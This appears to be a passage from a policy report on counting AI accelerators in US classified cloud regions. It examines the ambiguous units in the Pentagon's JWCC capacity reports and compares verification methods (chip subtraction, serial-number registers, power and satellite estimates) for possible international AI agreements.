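The two core counts for the same hardware differ by a factor of 126, and the TPUs add very little to either. If the company replaced its H100s with another 1,000 TPUs, it would have the same number of chips, but its core count would fall by at least 97%, to 4,000.

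A combined total for all processors would be even less useful. An ordinary server with two 64-core CPUs has 128 cores, about as many as an H100 has processing units. A reported total of 134,000 cores could therefore come from the 2,000 accelerators in the table or from about 1,050 servers with no accelerators.

The work statement has a more precise rule for a much smaller ambiguity, requiring companies to specify whether their megabytes are in base 2 or base 10, a difference of about 5%.

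A rule that counted chips would fix most of this. The company would list each accelerator model and the number installed, and the total for the example would be 2,000 regardless of how Nvidia and Google define their cores. Officials could add the four companies' figures together and compare them with delivery records, which also list whole chips or servers. Inspectors could also check the count in person, since chips are visible and cores are not. The rule would still need to define a chip, because some newer accelerators combine two pieces of silicon in one package. Counting packages would be simplest.

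Officials could also convert the chips into H100-equivalents. For 1,000 H100s, 1,000 TPUv7s and 1,000 Trainium2s, Epoch AI's conversions give:

1,000 + 2,300 + 670 = 3,970 H100-equivalents

The company does not need to report this figure, since anyone with the list of models can calculate it. Leaving it out is also better because speed depends on the kind of arithmetic and on manufacturers' specifications, so companies that each did their own conversion could report different figures for identical hardware.

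The Pentagon may not have to amend the contract to get such a list. The official who oversees JWCC can ask for extra reports on how the contract is deployed and used, and companies must work with that official to identify what is needed. A list of accelerators serving JWCC customers would fit that description, but a company might object to listing accelerators that serve other customers.

### Accelerators the report could miss

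**Other customers' use.** Intelligence agencies and contractors also use classified regions without going through JWCC. The company includes this use in its total, but the work statement does not clearly require a separate figure for it. If these customers use another 2,400 accelerators in the invented company's classified regions, those regions hold 6,000 accelerators, and the 3,600 counted from the report are only 60% of them.

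The revision may have widened this gap. The original version required figures for the Defense Department's use, which could have included purchases through other contracts. The revised version requires figures for JWCC use instead, so the National Security Agency's use of its own AWS contract, for example, would appear only in the company's overall total.

One more column, listing the number of accelerators installed in each zone, whoever uses them, would close the gap. The Pentagon could subtract the accelerators used under JWCC and the free ones from this number to find how many serve other customers. The intelligence agencies might object because this would reveal how much computing they rent.

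A core counts as free if it is neither allocated to an "application server" nor in use by one. An application server is a physical machine that hosts the services customers use. This definition works badly when a customer rents only two of a server's eight accelerators. The other six are not free, because they belong to an application server, but nobody is using them. A company could reasonably report either all eight or only two as in use. If it reported two, the other six would be left out of the report.

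It is also unclear whether the count would include other idle machines. A company might leave out servers that are still in their boxes, awaiting security approval or under repair, because they are not yet "available." It might also leave out spare machines it keeps in case another data center fails. Classified regions need many of these spares, so the omission could be large.

The definition of an application server mentions infrastructure and platform services but not software services. So if a military office uses a finished AI application, the company could argue that the accelerators running it don't belong in the computing figures. The broader instruction to report JWCC use by cloud service suggests that they do.

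**Field devices.** The company reports orders for field devices every month, along with the number that have been lost, destroyed or stopped working. The difference between the two gives a maximum for the number of working devices in military hands:

500 ordered − 40 lost or broken = at most 460

The true number is lower if the military has returned some of the devices. These figures are for devices, so an official would also need to know how many accelerators each device model contains.

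Timing can distort the numbers too. The storage figures are monthly averages, but there is no such rule for computing. If military offices use 3,000 accelerators at midday and 1,000 at night, a company could report either number, or something in between. Adding the accelerators in use to the free ones mostly removes this distortion, because an accelerator that nobody is using at night is normally free.

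### The right to inspect

A company must give the government access to the facilities, operations, documents, databases and staff it uses for JWCC work, including buildings that also serve commercial customers.

This access is for security. The government may inspect, investigate or audit to protect data, keep military computer systems working and preserve evidence of a crime. Counting accelerators is not a listed purpose, but a security inspector normally wants an inventory of the machines on a network, since an attacker could get in through an unlisted one. An inventory of a classified hall would contain most of the information needed to count its accelerators.

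The Pentagon has a better legal basis for checking the monthly report itself. Federal procurement rules let it inspect services to make sure they comply with the contract, and the contract requires the report. In its surveillance plan for JWCC, DISA reserves the right to monitor the contract in any way and at any time necessary to ensure compliance, including on the premises of companies and their subcontractors.

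Companies must also provide tools that let the government audit the physical location of any JWCC service or military data, at every classification level. Officials can follow up with a visit to help confirm that the machines in a reported zone are where the company says they are.

None of these powers clearly applies to a commercial data hall that does no JWCC work. The Pentagon can therefore check how many accelerators its own offices use much more easily than it can check the company's total capacity, and it needs both figures to calculate the military share.

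Invoices offer a check that needs no visit. The invented company reports 2,800 classified accelerators in use. Over a 30-day month, that should produce bills for about 2 million accelerator-hours:

2,800 × 720 hours = 2,016,000

If the invoices add up to only 1 million, the company has probably reported its busiest moment instead of an average. The check is less useful for services such as Bedrock, where customers usually pay by the amount of text a model processes. It does not work for free machines.

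### Whether the reports exist

The released documents are good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted and how it planned to check the results, but they were written before the award, so they cannot show whether any company delivered a report. It is unclear whether any has and, if so, which definition of a core it used and whether anyone has audited its figures.

George Lamb of the Pentagon said in 2025 that he could measure what came through JWCC. He was discussing spending, which he could have taken from orders and invoices alone, so his remark is only weak evidence that the Pentagon receives usage data.

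Under DISA's plan, officials check a random sample of the computing figures every month. The figures must be "sufficient as required for analysis," but there is no required level of accuracy, so a report that defines a core in an unusual way could pass. DISA also set a more ambitious goal that companies do not have to meet, a continuous real-time reading of JWCC use compared with industry and with the government as a whole.

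The plan requires officials to record the date of each inspection, who carried it out, what they examined, the standard they applied and the result. They also write a monthly summary for the contracting officer. If officials have followed the plan, these records should exist. No one outside the government may see the inspection schedule. The plan is not part of the contract, so DISA can change it without the companies' consent.

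The capacity figures may be classified. The revision added an instruction that companies should mark each part of the usage report with its classification, apparently because the number of processors in a secret region might be sensitive. The markings could make a limited release easier, because officials can remove the classified parts and keep the rest.

Someone could use the US Freedom of Information Act to request the delivery dates and inspection results without the capacity figures. The government can withhold classified information and companies' confidential business information, which probably includes those figures. It would have less reason to withhold a list of delivery dates, which would be enough to show whether the reports exist.

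### Reporting under the successor contract

It is unclear whether Core, the contract that will replace JWCC, keeps the monthly capacity report, drops it or defines its units better.

DISA's draft work statement from May gives some reason to expect continuity with JWCC. According to DefenseScoop, the draft includes simulated cyberattacks by National Security Agency-certified teams on both the government's and the companies' parts of the cloud, as JWCC does. It also calls for services that keep operating "despite catastrophic failure of portions of the infrastructure," a phrase taken word for word from JWCC's work statement. DISA may have reused the reporting section too, but DefenseScoop does not mention capacity reports, and companies were able to object to the draft before DISA completed the final version.

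The same reporting requirement would produce different information under Core. Civilian agencies would also be buyers, so Core's share of a company's capacity would include civilian use. To show the military share, the report would need to identify the customer as well as the classification level.

It would also cover only the hyperscalers. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *JWCC Draft Performance Work Statement (PWS)* (2026), the notice that accompanied the draft, said that the draft applied only to the hyperscaler contract and that information about the rest of the marketplace would follow. Any accelerators that smaller providers install for classified work will go unreported unless DISA writes a similar duty into Premier, the contract for those providers.

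The changeover could cause double counting. Existing JWCC orders may run until December 2028, so a company could report under both contracts for a year or more. Accelerators in use would appear under one contract or the other, but a free accelerator in a secret region is available to customers of both. If the invented company listed its 800 free classified accelerators in each report, the combined total would be 1,600.

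## Could an outside party check a separate count?

Suppose the United States declared that its classified regions held 40,000 accelerators. Another country would want to check the figure, but American officials would be very unlikely to let its inspectors into a top-secret hall. The inspectors could still check it from outside by subtracting the chips they find in commercial sites from the number delivered, tracking individual chips by serial number to the entrance of the classified hall, or estimating how many chips a building holds from its power supply and cooling.

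*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work. It concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Counting chips should be easier, because nobody has to know what the chips are calculating. It still takes cooperation, and both subtraction and serial-number tracking would depend on governments having the substantial political will that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes.

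### Subtraction

Inspectors who cannot see the classified chips can try to count all the others:

classified chips = chips delivered − chips verified in commercial sites − chips lost or scrapped

To do this, they need an accurate delivery total, access to the commercial sites and good records of losses. They also have to assume that every remaining chip is in a classified region.

The classified stock is a small difference between two very large numbers, so a small percentage error in either one can exceed it. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If inspectors knew that total to within 2%, their estimate of the classified stock could still be off by 400,000 H100-equivalents. The totals have grown since then, so a 2% error would now be larger.

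| Stock | Size | Uncertainty at 2% | Uncertainty at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2025 | 20 million | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| World, December 2026 | 50 million | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| United States, December 2026 | 36 million | 720,000 | 36,000 |
| One company | 3 million | 60,000 | 3,000 |

If Amazon had already finished its planned government data centers and a tenth of their capacity were classified, the classified part would hold 83,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents. A 2% error in the American total would be about five times the higher figure.

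Checking one company at a time works better because the total is smaller. One company could realistically own three million H100-equivalents, since the five largest hyperscalers averaged about 2.8 million each at the end of 2025. If the count for such a company had an uncertainty of 60,000, inspectors could detect a classified stock of 83,000 but not the few thousand accelerators that the military appears to rent through JWCC.

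The table allows for an error in only one number, and the subtraction uses three. In this invented example, a company's figures seem to confirm the declared 40,000:

| Item | Chips | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 3,000,000 | 30,000 (1%) |
| Verified in commercial sites | 2,900,000 | 29,000 (1%) |
| Lost or scrapped | 60,000 | 12,000 (20%) |
| Left over | 40,000 | About 43,000 |

Unrelated errors partly cancel, so the combined error is less than their sum:

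√(30,000² + 29,000² + 12,000²) ≈ 43,000

The true number could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 83,000. If inspectors reduced the error to 0.1% for deliveries and commercial sites and to 5% for losses, the combined error would fall to about 5,000, which is small enough to make the result useful.

An error of 0.1% may be achievable with full access, because chips can be counted individually and are kept in locked buildings, and a company with 3 million of them, worth perhaps $75 billion, has its own reasons to track them. Public estimates are much less accurate. For a company with an estimated 3 million chips, a typical 90% confidence interval from Epoch AI would run from 2 million to 4.5 million.

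Estimates for single companies also depend on considerable judgment. Nvidia has said its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, but it does not say how much each one buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes dividing that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then adjusting the result. One adjustment for 2025 moved a percentage point from Google's share to Amazon's. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, so one point equaled about 30,000 in that quarter alone.

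Estimates of the world total are just as imprecise. Using Epoch AI's data, Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 large sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. That implies a world total of about 44 million. But if the world stock at the end of 2025 had grown 2.6-fold a year, it would have reached only about 35 million by July. The 9 million gap between these estimates is far larger than any plausible classified stock.

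The counting date matters too. Manufacturers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or nearly 50,000 a day. If the delivery records ran one week later than the site inventories, about 340,000 would seem to be missing worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also notes that chip vendors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server builder, and that installation can take weeks or months more. Inspectors would have to choose a single day and count the chips in warehouses and trucks as well as those already installed.

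The weakest premise is that everything left over is classified, because the leftover figure also includes any chip that inspectors failed to find, such as one in a university laboratory, a small cloud company or a smuggler's warehouse. Smuggling alone could be large enough to matter, since *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Customs records cannot settle the number because they conflict. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

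A government could exploit the same weakness to hide classified chips. It could report 40,000 chips as scrapped and install them in a secret region, and the subtraction would still balance. Inspectors could prevent this by watching the company destroy chips, or by deducting only chips whose remains they had seen.

Subtraction can still rule out a very large hidden stock. One-tenth of American AI computing would be about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, five times the uncertainty from a 2% error. If other countries only need to know that the classified share is not that large, a 2% error is small enough.

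### Registers of serial numbers

A register lists each chip individually, so no one has to find a small number by subtracting one large number from another. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a directory of who owned each AI chip, with a record of every transfer from the factory to the final owner. Inspectors would use it to choose chips at random and check whether anyone had used them for a forbidden training run. Countries would have to maintain the directory together, because no single country could monitor the whole supply chain.

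*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) developed the idea into an international registry, with a physical identifier on each chip. To produce a separate count, the registry would also have to record each time a chip entered or left a classified hall.

| Who | What they would record |
|---|---|
| Chip factory | An identifier for each chip, and the total number made |
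| Server builder | Which chips went into which server |
| Cloud company | The location of each server, and every transfer, repair and disposal |
| Checker at the classified door | The identifier of every chip that goes in or comes out |

The separate count is then the number of chips that have gone into the hall minus the number that have come out, so nobody has to see the hall.

Having foreign inspectors check chips at the building's door would be awkward, since even its location may be secret. The handover could instead take place at an ordinary warehouse. Inspectors would scan the servers there, government drivers would take them away, and the chips would count as classified from then on. The other country would learn the number and models of the chips, but not where they went. It would have to either keep chips that never came back in the count permanently or agree on some proof that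 they had been destroyed.

A company could cheat by moving chips into a classified hall without recording it. Inspectors could discover this in the commercial halls, because the chips would be missing from the places where the register lists them. They would not need to check every chip. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing and inspectors check *n* at random, then:

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

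If a company with 3 million registered chips had secretly moved 30,000 of them, or 1%, then 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 3,000 were missing, the same chance would take about 3,000 checks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends random audits for a similar reason, since a data center that can train a leading model needs so many chips that an auditor would not have to check them all. One missing chip could be a clerical error, so inspectors would need to agree in advance on how many missing chips call for an investigation.

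The checks must also come at short notice, because a company with a week's warning could move chips back from the classified hall for the inspection and return them afterward.

A full list of a company's chips and their locations would be valuable to a competitor or a spy. Harack and colleagues describe a tool that could help, the cryptographic commitment, which is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. The string does not reveal the data, but it lets others confirm later that the data has not changed. A company could hand over a commitment for each entry in its register, then reveal only the entries that inspectors picked. If the company altered an entry after inspectors picked it, the entry would not match its commitment. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues more generally that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to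 reveal their secrets.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a chip registry as feasible in the near term and compares it to the accounting system for nuclear material. The small number of factories that can make advanced chips should help. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen worldwide in 2023 that could produce them at the required precision. Tracking the chips after they leave the factory is harder. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes the difficulty of accounting for millions of individual chips at every stage of the supply chain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that a registry can become merely symbolic without routine checks.

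Chips sold before the register opened would be the largest source of error at first. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that a developer training a model could add older, unregistered chips to newer ones without a regulator noticing. If the register opened today and covered only new chips, about 36 million H100-equivalents in the United States would be outside it. At the current growth rate, they would make up only about 15% of the American stock in two years, but most would still be working, and a small fraction of them could fill every classified region. The companies would therefore have to register their existing chips, and inspectors would have to check those entries too.

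Once the existing chips are on the list, the weakest assumption is that the factory reports every chip it makes. A random check can show that a registered chip is missing, but a chip that was never registered would not show up as missing. To detect unreported chips, inspectors would need to compare the number of registered chips with the factory's silicon wafer use and its records of defective chips. Shavit also suggested tracking sales of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so that no country could open a new factory unnoticed.

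### Chip-tracking bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smugglers from taking American AI chips to China, is the bill in Congress closest to this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, cited unnamed sources who expected an amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Negotiations were still under way in mid-November, with a final text due in December.

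The bill would do little for a separate count because it covers only chips that go abroad. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. An August 2025 text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) had the same limit. Neither version would cover a server that goes straight to a data center in Virginia and stays there.

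Some of the bill's methods would still be useful within the United States. The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among several ways to verify a chip's location, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories." Rehman objects that periodic visits are too predictable, and that an owner could move incriminating items before the auditors came. The same objection applies to inspecting commercial data halls for a separate count.

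The chip could also report its own location. Trusted servers send it a signal and measure how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between chip and server. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said Nvidia had put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

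Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of location check, and Jacob Feldgoise, one of them, explained the results to Tavenner. Only physical inspections and these timed signals met all their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Inventory software was not secure enough, and a register that relied only on the cloud companies' own databases would probably have the same weakness. In the more than 10 million scenarios the researchers simulated, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

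Timed signals would not work well for classified regions, though. A chip on a closed network cannot respond to a server on the public internet. The method is also too coarse for a shared campus. Light in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so an extra millisecond in the round trip corresponds to about 100 kilometers of distance. That can distinguish Virginia from Shanghai but not a classified hall from the commercial one next to it. The signals could help with the commercial count by showing which registered chips had stopped responding. Inspectors would then have to find out whether each one had broken down, lost its connection or been moved into a classified hall.

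The Senate passed another measure, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, in May 2026. Senator Warner's office (2026) describes it as a way to reward whistleblowers who report illegal exports. Their tips might expose a false declaration, but they would not produce a list of chips.

### Power and satellite images

Satellites can observe a country without its permission. Harack and colleagues expect such methods to show the "broad shape" of a country's activities, including its investments in computing and electricity, and to make it harder to leave whole sites out of a declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and infrared images with news reports, social media posts, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious sites.

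The method works best on a site that does nothing but classified AI work. Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. An analyst can count the cooling units, estimate how much heat each one can remove and subtract an allowance for spares. The size of the substation and the number of backup generators provide a check on the result. The last step is to convert power into chips:

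50 megawatts ÷ 2 kilowatts per accelerator = 25,000 accelerators

The possible error is large. Epoch AI's margin for its own capacity estimates is a factor of 1.4 either way, which would put this site between 36 and 70 megawatts. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per accelerator, the site could hold about 18,000 to 50,000 accelerators.

The weakest assumption is that the power goes to accelerators. A secret data center full of storage drives and ordinary processors would have much the same cooling equipment, but its accelerator count would be close to zero. Infrared images can help identify an empty building by showing whether it gives off heat, but they might not distinguish 10,000 accelerators at full load from 20,000 at half load. An analyst can therefore estimate a rough maximum with more confidence than a minimum.

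Even the maximum is useful only for large sites. The spending estimates suggest that the military rents about 2,400 to 12,700 accelerators for classified work under JWCC. If the four companies spread them evenly over 12 sites, the fewest the contract allows, each site would have 200 to 1,060 accelerators, which would need 0.4 to 2.1 megawatts, as much as many ordinary server rooms use.

Public surveys of AI data centers miss a great deal, even among commercial sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its collection of more than 500 systems captured 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The survey of large sites that Liang reported on did a little better, at 27%. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so they should find more, but they do not publish their results.

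On a campus shared with commercial buildings, a classified building's power use would easily fall within the same margin of error applied to the whole site. If the building has its own cooling equipment and someone has identified it as classified, an analyst can estimate its power use separately. If a classified hall is inside a commercial building, an analyst cannot measure it separately from above.

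Subtraction is also harder when classified and commercial halls share a site. Officials who worry about foreigners near a classified hall may restrict visits to the commercial halls around it, and every hall that inspectors cannot enter adds to the leftover figure. Harack and colleagues' best practices for verification include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, but JWCC's siting rules allow companies to put it near them.

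With the host's cooperation, inspectors could still estimate how many chips a closed hall can run by measuring the power cables that enter it. If the hall can draw at most 3 megawatts, it can run at most about 2,100 H100s, or 1,500 newer accelerators that need 2 kilowatts each. The hall could hold more chips, but it could not run them all at full power. The inspectors would have to confirm that they had found every cable, and the United States might consider the hall's power use itself secret.

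### How well a large stock could be hidden

No single check is reliable enough, and Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to combine several. One check can reveal a hidden stock that another would miss. Suppose the United States declared 40,000 classified accelerators but had 240,000. The extra 200,000 would need about 400 megawatts. A single new site drawing that much power would be hard to hide from satellites, but the same load spread across 40 halls of 10 megawatts each, inside commercial campuses, would probably go unnoticed.

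The chips would leave a gap at whichever company supplied them. If they all came from one company with 3 million chips, subtraction with a margin of 43,000 would reveal the gap. If four such companies supplied 50,000 each, the gap at each would barely exceed the margin. But 50,000 is about 1.7% of 3 million, so with a complete register, roughly 180 random checks at one company would have a 95% chance of finding a missing chip.

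The government could escape all three checks only by using chips that no factory had registered and spreading them among sites too small to attract attention. It might be able to hide a few thousand chips this way, but hiding two hundred thousand would require a chip factory, several server builders and the data center operators to keep the secret.

Movable data centers are harder to check. Harack and colleagues list data centers in shipping containers as a subject for further research, because armed forces may want to keep them at undisclosed locations for security. Inspectors with a register could count the chips as workers loaded them into the container. After that, they could not confirm that the chips were still inside unless the military agreed to bring the container back.

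## Should classified capacity be declared separately?

A government that joins an agreement on AI computing can leave out its classified accelerators, include them in a national total, declare a separate total for them, or list them site by site. The choice matters even if outsiders can check a declaration only roughly, because a government breaks the agreement by making a false declaration but not by leaving classified capacity undeclared. But a fuller declaration also gives a rival more information. Harack and colleagues call this the "transparency-security tradeoff", in which the openness that proves a state is complying may also make it less secure.

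### Four ways to treat classified chips

Suppose the United States has 36 million accelerators, and 40,000 of them are in classified regions at 12 sites.

| Option | What the US declares | What a rival would learn | Main risk for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 35,960,000 unclassified chips | Nothing about the classified stock | The rival gets the same exemption |
| National total | 36,000,000 chips | The size of the whole stock | Inspectors cannot find 40,000 of the chips and may suspect cheating |
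| One classified figure | 35,960,000 unclassified and 40,000 classified | The size of the classified stock and, over time, its growth | The rival notices a build-up |
| Site by site | 12 locations with a figure for each | Where the chips are and which sites are growing | The rival has a list of targets for spies, saboteurs and missiles |

Leaving the chips out does little harm if the agreement limits each country's total computing, since 40,000 is only 0.1% of the American stock. It does much more harm if the agreement limits how large a model anyone may train. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that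 limit. The 40,000 classified chips are 2,500 times as many:

2 years ÷ 2,500 ≈ 7 hours

This assumes all the chips could work on one run without losing efficiency, which is unlikely across 12 sites. But even 4,000 of them at a single site would finish the run in about three days.

A national total keeps the number of classified chips secret only while the count of other chips is imprecise. If inspectors verified all 35,960,000 unclassified chips, they could subtract them from the declared total and find that 40,000 were classified. As inspections improved, the national total would therefore gradually come to reveal as much as a separate declaration.

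The draft treaty takes the site-by-site approach. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its AI chips. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The rule covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would qualify, so the register would probably include most classified halls that run large AI models.

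Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that countries may consider it unfair to treat some sites more leniently than others.

Rivals have exchanged such lists before. The parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty provided inventories of their largest warships, and under the 1991 START I treaty the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. A classified exchange keeps the list from the public and from third countries, but not from the rival most likely to use it. The superpowers could already see many of each other's missile silos from space. A classified hall inside a commercial building is much harder to find, so listing it would give away more.

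### The argument for one figure

The case for declaring a single classified total rests on three premises:

1. A total reveals little about what the military and intelligence agencies do with their chips.
2. An unexplained gap in a country's count causes more suspicion than a number would.
3. The government already has the figure, so declaring it would cost little.

### What a rival could learn from a total

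A declaration of 40,000 chips would not show which agencies use them, which models they run or where they are. The same hardware could translate intercepted messages one day and simulate missile flights the next.

The most detailed official objection to publishing totals comes from a lawsuit over the US intelligence budget. In *Declaration of George J. Tenet*, Tenet (2003), then director of central intelligence, compared the total to the border of a jigsaw puzzle, which helps a rival place the pieces it knows and test the ones it only suspects.

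The objection applies well to chips. JWCC spending suggests that the Pentagon rents 2,400 to 12,700 accelerators for classified work. A rival could infer from a declared total of 40,000 that roughly 27,000 to 38,000 are spares or serve other customers, notably the intelligence agencies. That would give the rival a rough idea of the scale of intelligence computing, which no agency has published.

A series of totals would reveal more, because a sudden rise could indicate a military build-up. But the world's stock of AI computing has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. A classified stock of 40,000 H100-equivalents that kept pace would reach 104,000 in a year, so only faster growth would suggest a shift toward military use. A declaration that counted chips instead of computing power could hide growth, because replacing 40,000 H100s with 40,000 of Google's TPUv7s would more than double the computing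 power without changing the count.

The government could declare a range, such as 25,000 to 50,000, to make the trend harder to read. But the other country would want the figure partly to see a build-up coming, so a range wide enough to hide one would be of little use to it.

### Whether a number would reduce suspicion

Excessive nuclear secrecy "creates mistrust" and encourages worst-case planning, according to *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group. Similar mistrust could easily arise over AI chips, because it is unclear who owns many of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4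 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

A declaration of 40,000 would account for about 1% of that last group. A country that suspected the United States of hiding 500,000 chips would have little reason to change its mind, especially as a figure as small as 40,000 would be hard to confirm from outside. A more trusting country might believe a false declaration and put less effort into looking for undeclared sites.

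Declaring a number that can't be checked is still better than declaring nothing in one respect, because evidence may later contradict it. If a whistleblower reveals a classified hall with 60,000 accelerators, a declared total of 40,000 is false. Without a declaration, the same revelation shows only that the hall exists. A government that expects leaks therefore has a reason to declare honestly, or at least to avoid a very large lie.

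### How long a figure stays accurate

The government already has only part of the figure. JWCC's monthly report should give the Pentagon much of it, if the companies file the report in usable units, but the report omits or does not clearly count chips that serve other customers. Someone would also have to add figures from the intelligence agencies and the nuclear weapons agency. The government would still have to decide whether to release the combined figure. According to FAS, the Energy Department did not object to declassifying the 2018 warhead total, but the Defense Department did.

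A bigger problem is that the figure can go out of date. There seems to be no public evidence on how quickly a company can move accelerators from commercial to classified use, but a few weeks seems plausible if it has a cleared hall with spare space and power. A company with 3 million chips that moved 1% of them would raise the classified stock from 40,000 to 70,000. With yearly declarations, the other country might not find out for most of a year.

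The draft treaty's 90-day updates would shorten the delay to about three months. Its 14-day notice rule would reveal a transfer in advance, which a military preparing for a crisis would probably resist. But the draft lets countries wait until afterward to report emergency transfers made for security reasons, so a government could use that exception when the information mattered most.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests requiring data centers and storage sites to keep newly received chips for a minimum period, so that inspectors have time to examine them. The idea comes from nuclear inspections. The rule would stop a company from rushing new chips through a commercial hall to a classified one, but the company could still immediately move chips that had already been in the commercial hall for the minimum period.

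A country could also declare the maximum number of accelerators its classified halls can power. Adding power usually takes much longer than moving servers, so this maximum would stay accurate longer than a count of installed accelerators. It would also reveal how much room the military had left for growth.

### Nuclear material outside inspection

Rules for nuclear inspections already include something close to a single classified figure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its model agreement, INFCIRC/153, lets these countries withdraw material from inspection for military uses that their promise allows, such as submarine reactor fuel. Paragraph 14 covers this exemption, according to *Legal Foundations of Safeguards*, a training page from PNNL, a US national laboratory.

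Under paragraph 14, the country must tell the IAEA about the activity and make clear that it will not use the material in nuclear weapons. It must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material in the country, and of any exports. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

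A chip agreement could copy most of this. The country would declare the number and models of its classified accelerators, inspectors would stay out of the classified halls, and any chip that returned to a commercial hall would again be subject to inspection.

The IAEA normally has records of nuclear material before a country withdraws it, so it can compare the declared total with its own accounts. Nobody has comparable records for chips, so an agreement would first need a register of them. The model agreement requires the IAEA to report how much material it cannot account for and how accurate that figure is. Chip inspectors would need a similar rule so that countries did not treat every small discrepancy as cheating.

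The exemption is also weak evidence of what the United States or China would accept. The model agreement is for countries without nuclear weapons, so neither country had to accept those terms for its own military material.

The largest difference is how quickly a permitted use can become a forbidden one. A country has to remove and process submarine fuel before making a bomb from it, whereas a company can switch an accelerator from running an approved model to training a banned one by loading different software. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a researcher's working draft, argues that even a model's total training computation is too coarse a measure for checking rules on how countries develop and use AI. A count of chips gives even less information about their use. One classified figure would therefore work much better for an agreement about how much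 computing each country has than for one about how each country uses it.

### The warhead total

In 2010 the United States disclosed that it had 5,113 nuclear warheads in September 2009. The U.S. government's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) argued that openness would help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and support further reductions in their number. The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) put the stockpile at 3,748 in September 2023 and listed the total for every year since 1962, but did not give the warheads' locations.

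Outsiders do study the trend. The War Zone's *Newly Declassified Data Shows Unexplained Increase In U.S. Nuclear Warhead Stockpile* noted a rise from 3,785 warheads in 2018 to 3,805 in 2019. If 20 extra warheads attracted attention, tens of thousands of extra accelerators certainly would. The United States nevertheless published the series, so its officials must have judged at the time that the benefits outweighed this drawback.

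The warhead figure released in 2010 was believable partly because independent researchers had already estimated 5,200 warheads, less than 2% above the official number. Estimates for classified accelerators range from a few thousand to several hundred thousand, depending mainly on how much of Amazon's planned construction is both finished and for classified use, so outsiders could not tell whether a declaration of 10,000, 40,000 or 400,000 was closest to the truth.

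Warheads also have no civilian use, so no company has a commercial stock of them that it could hand to the military. Their number changes slowly, so a total from September is still nearly right in December.

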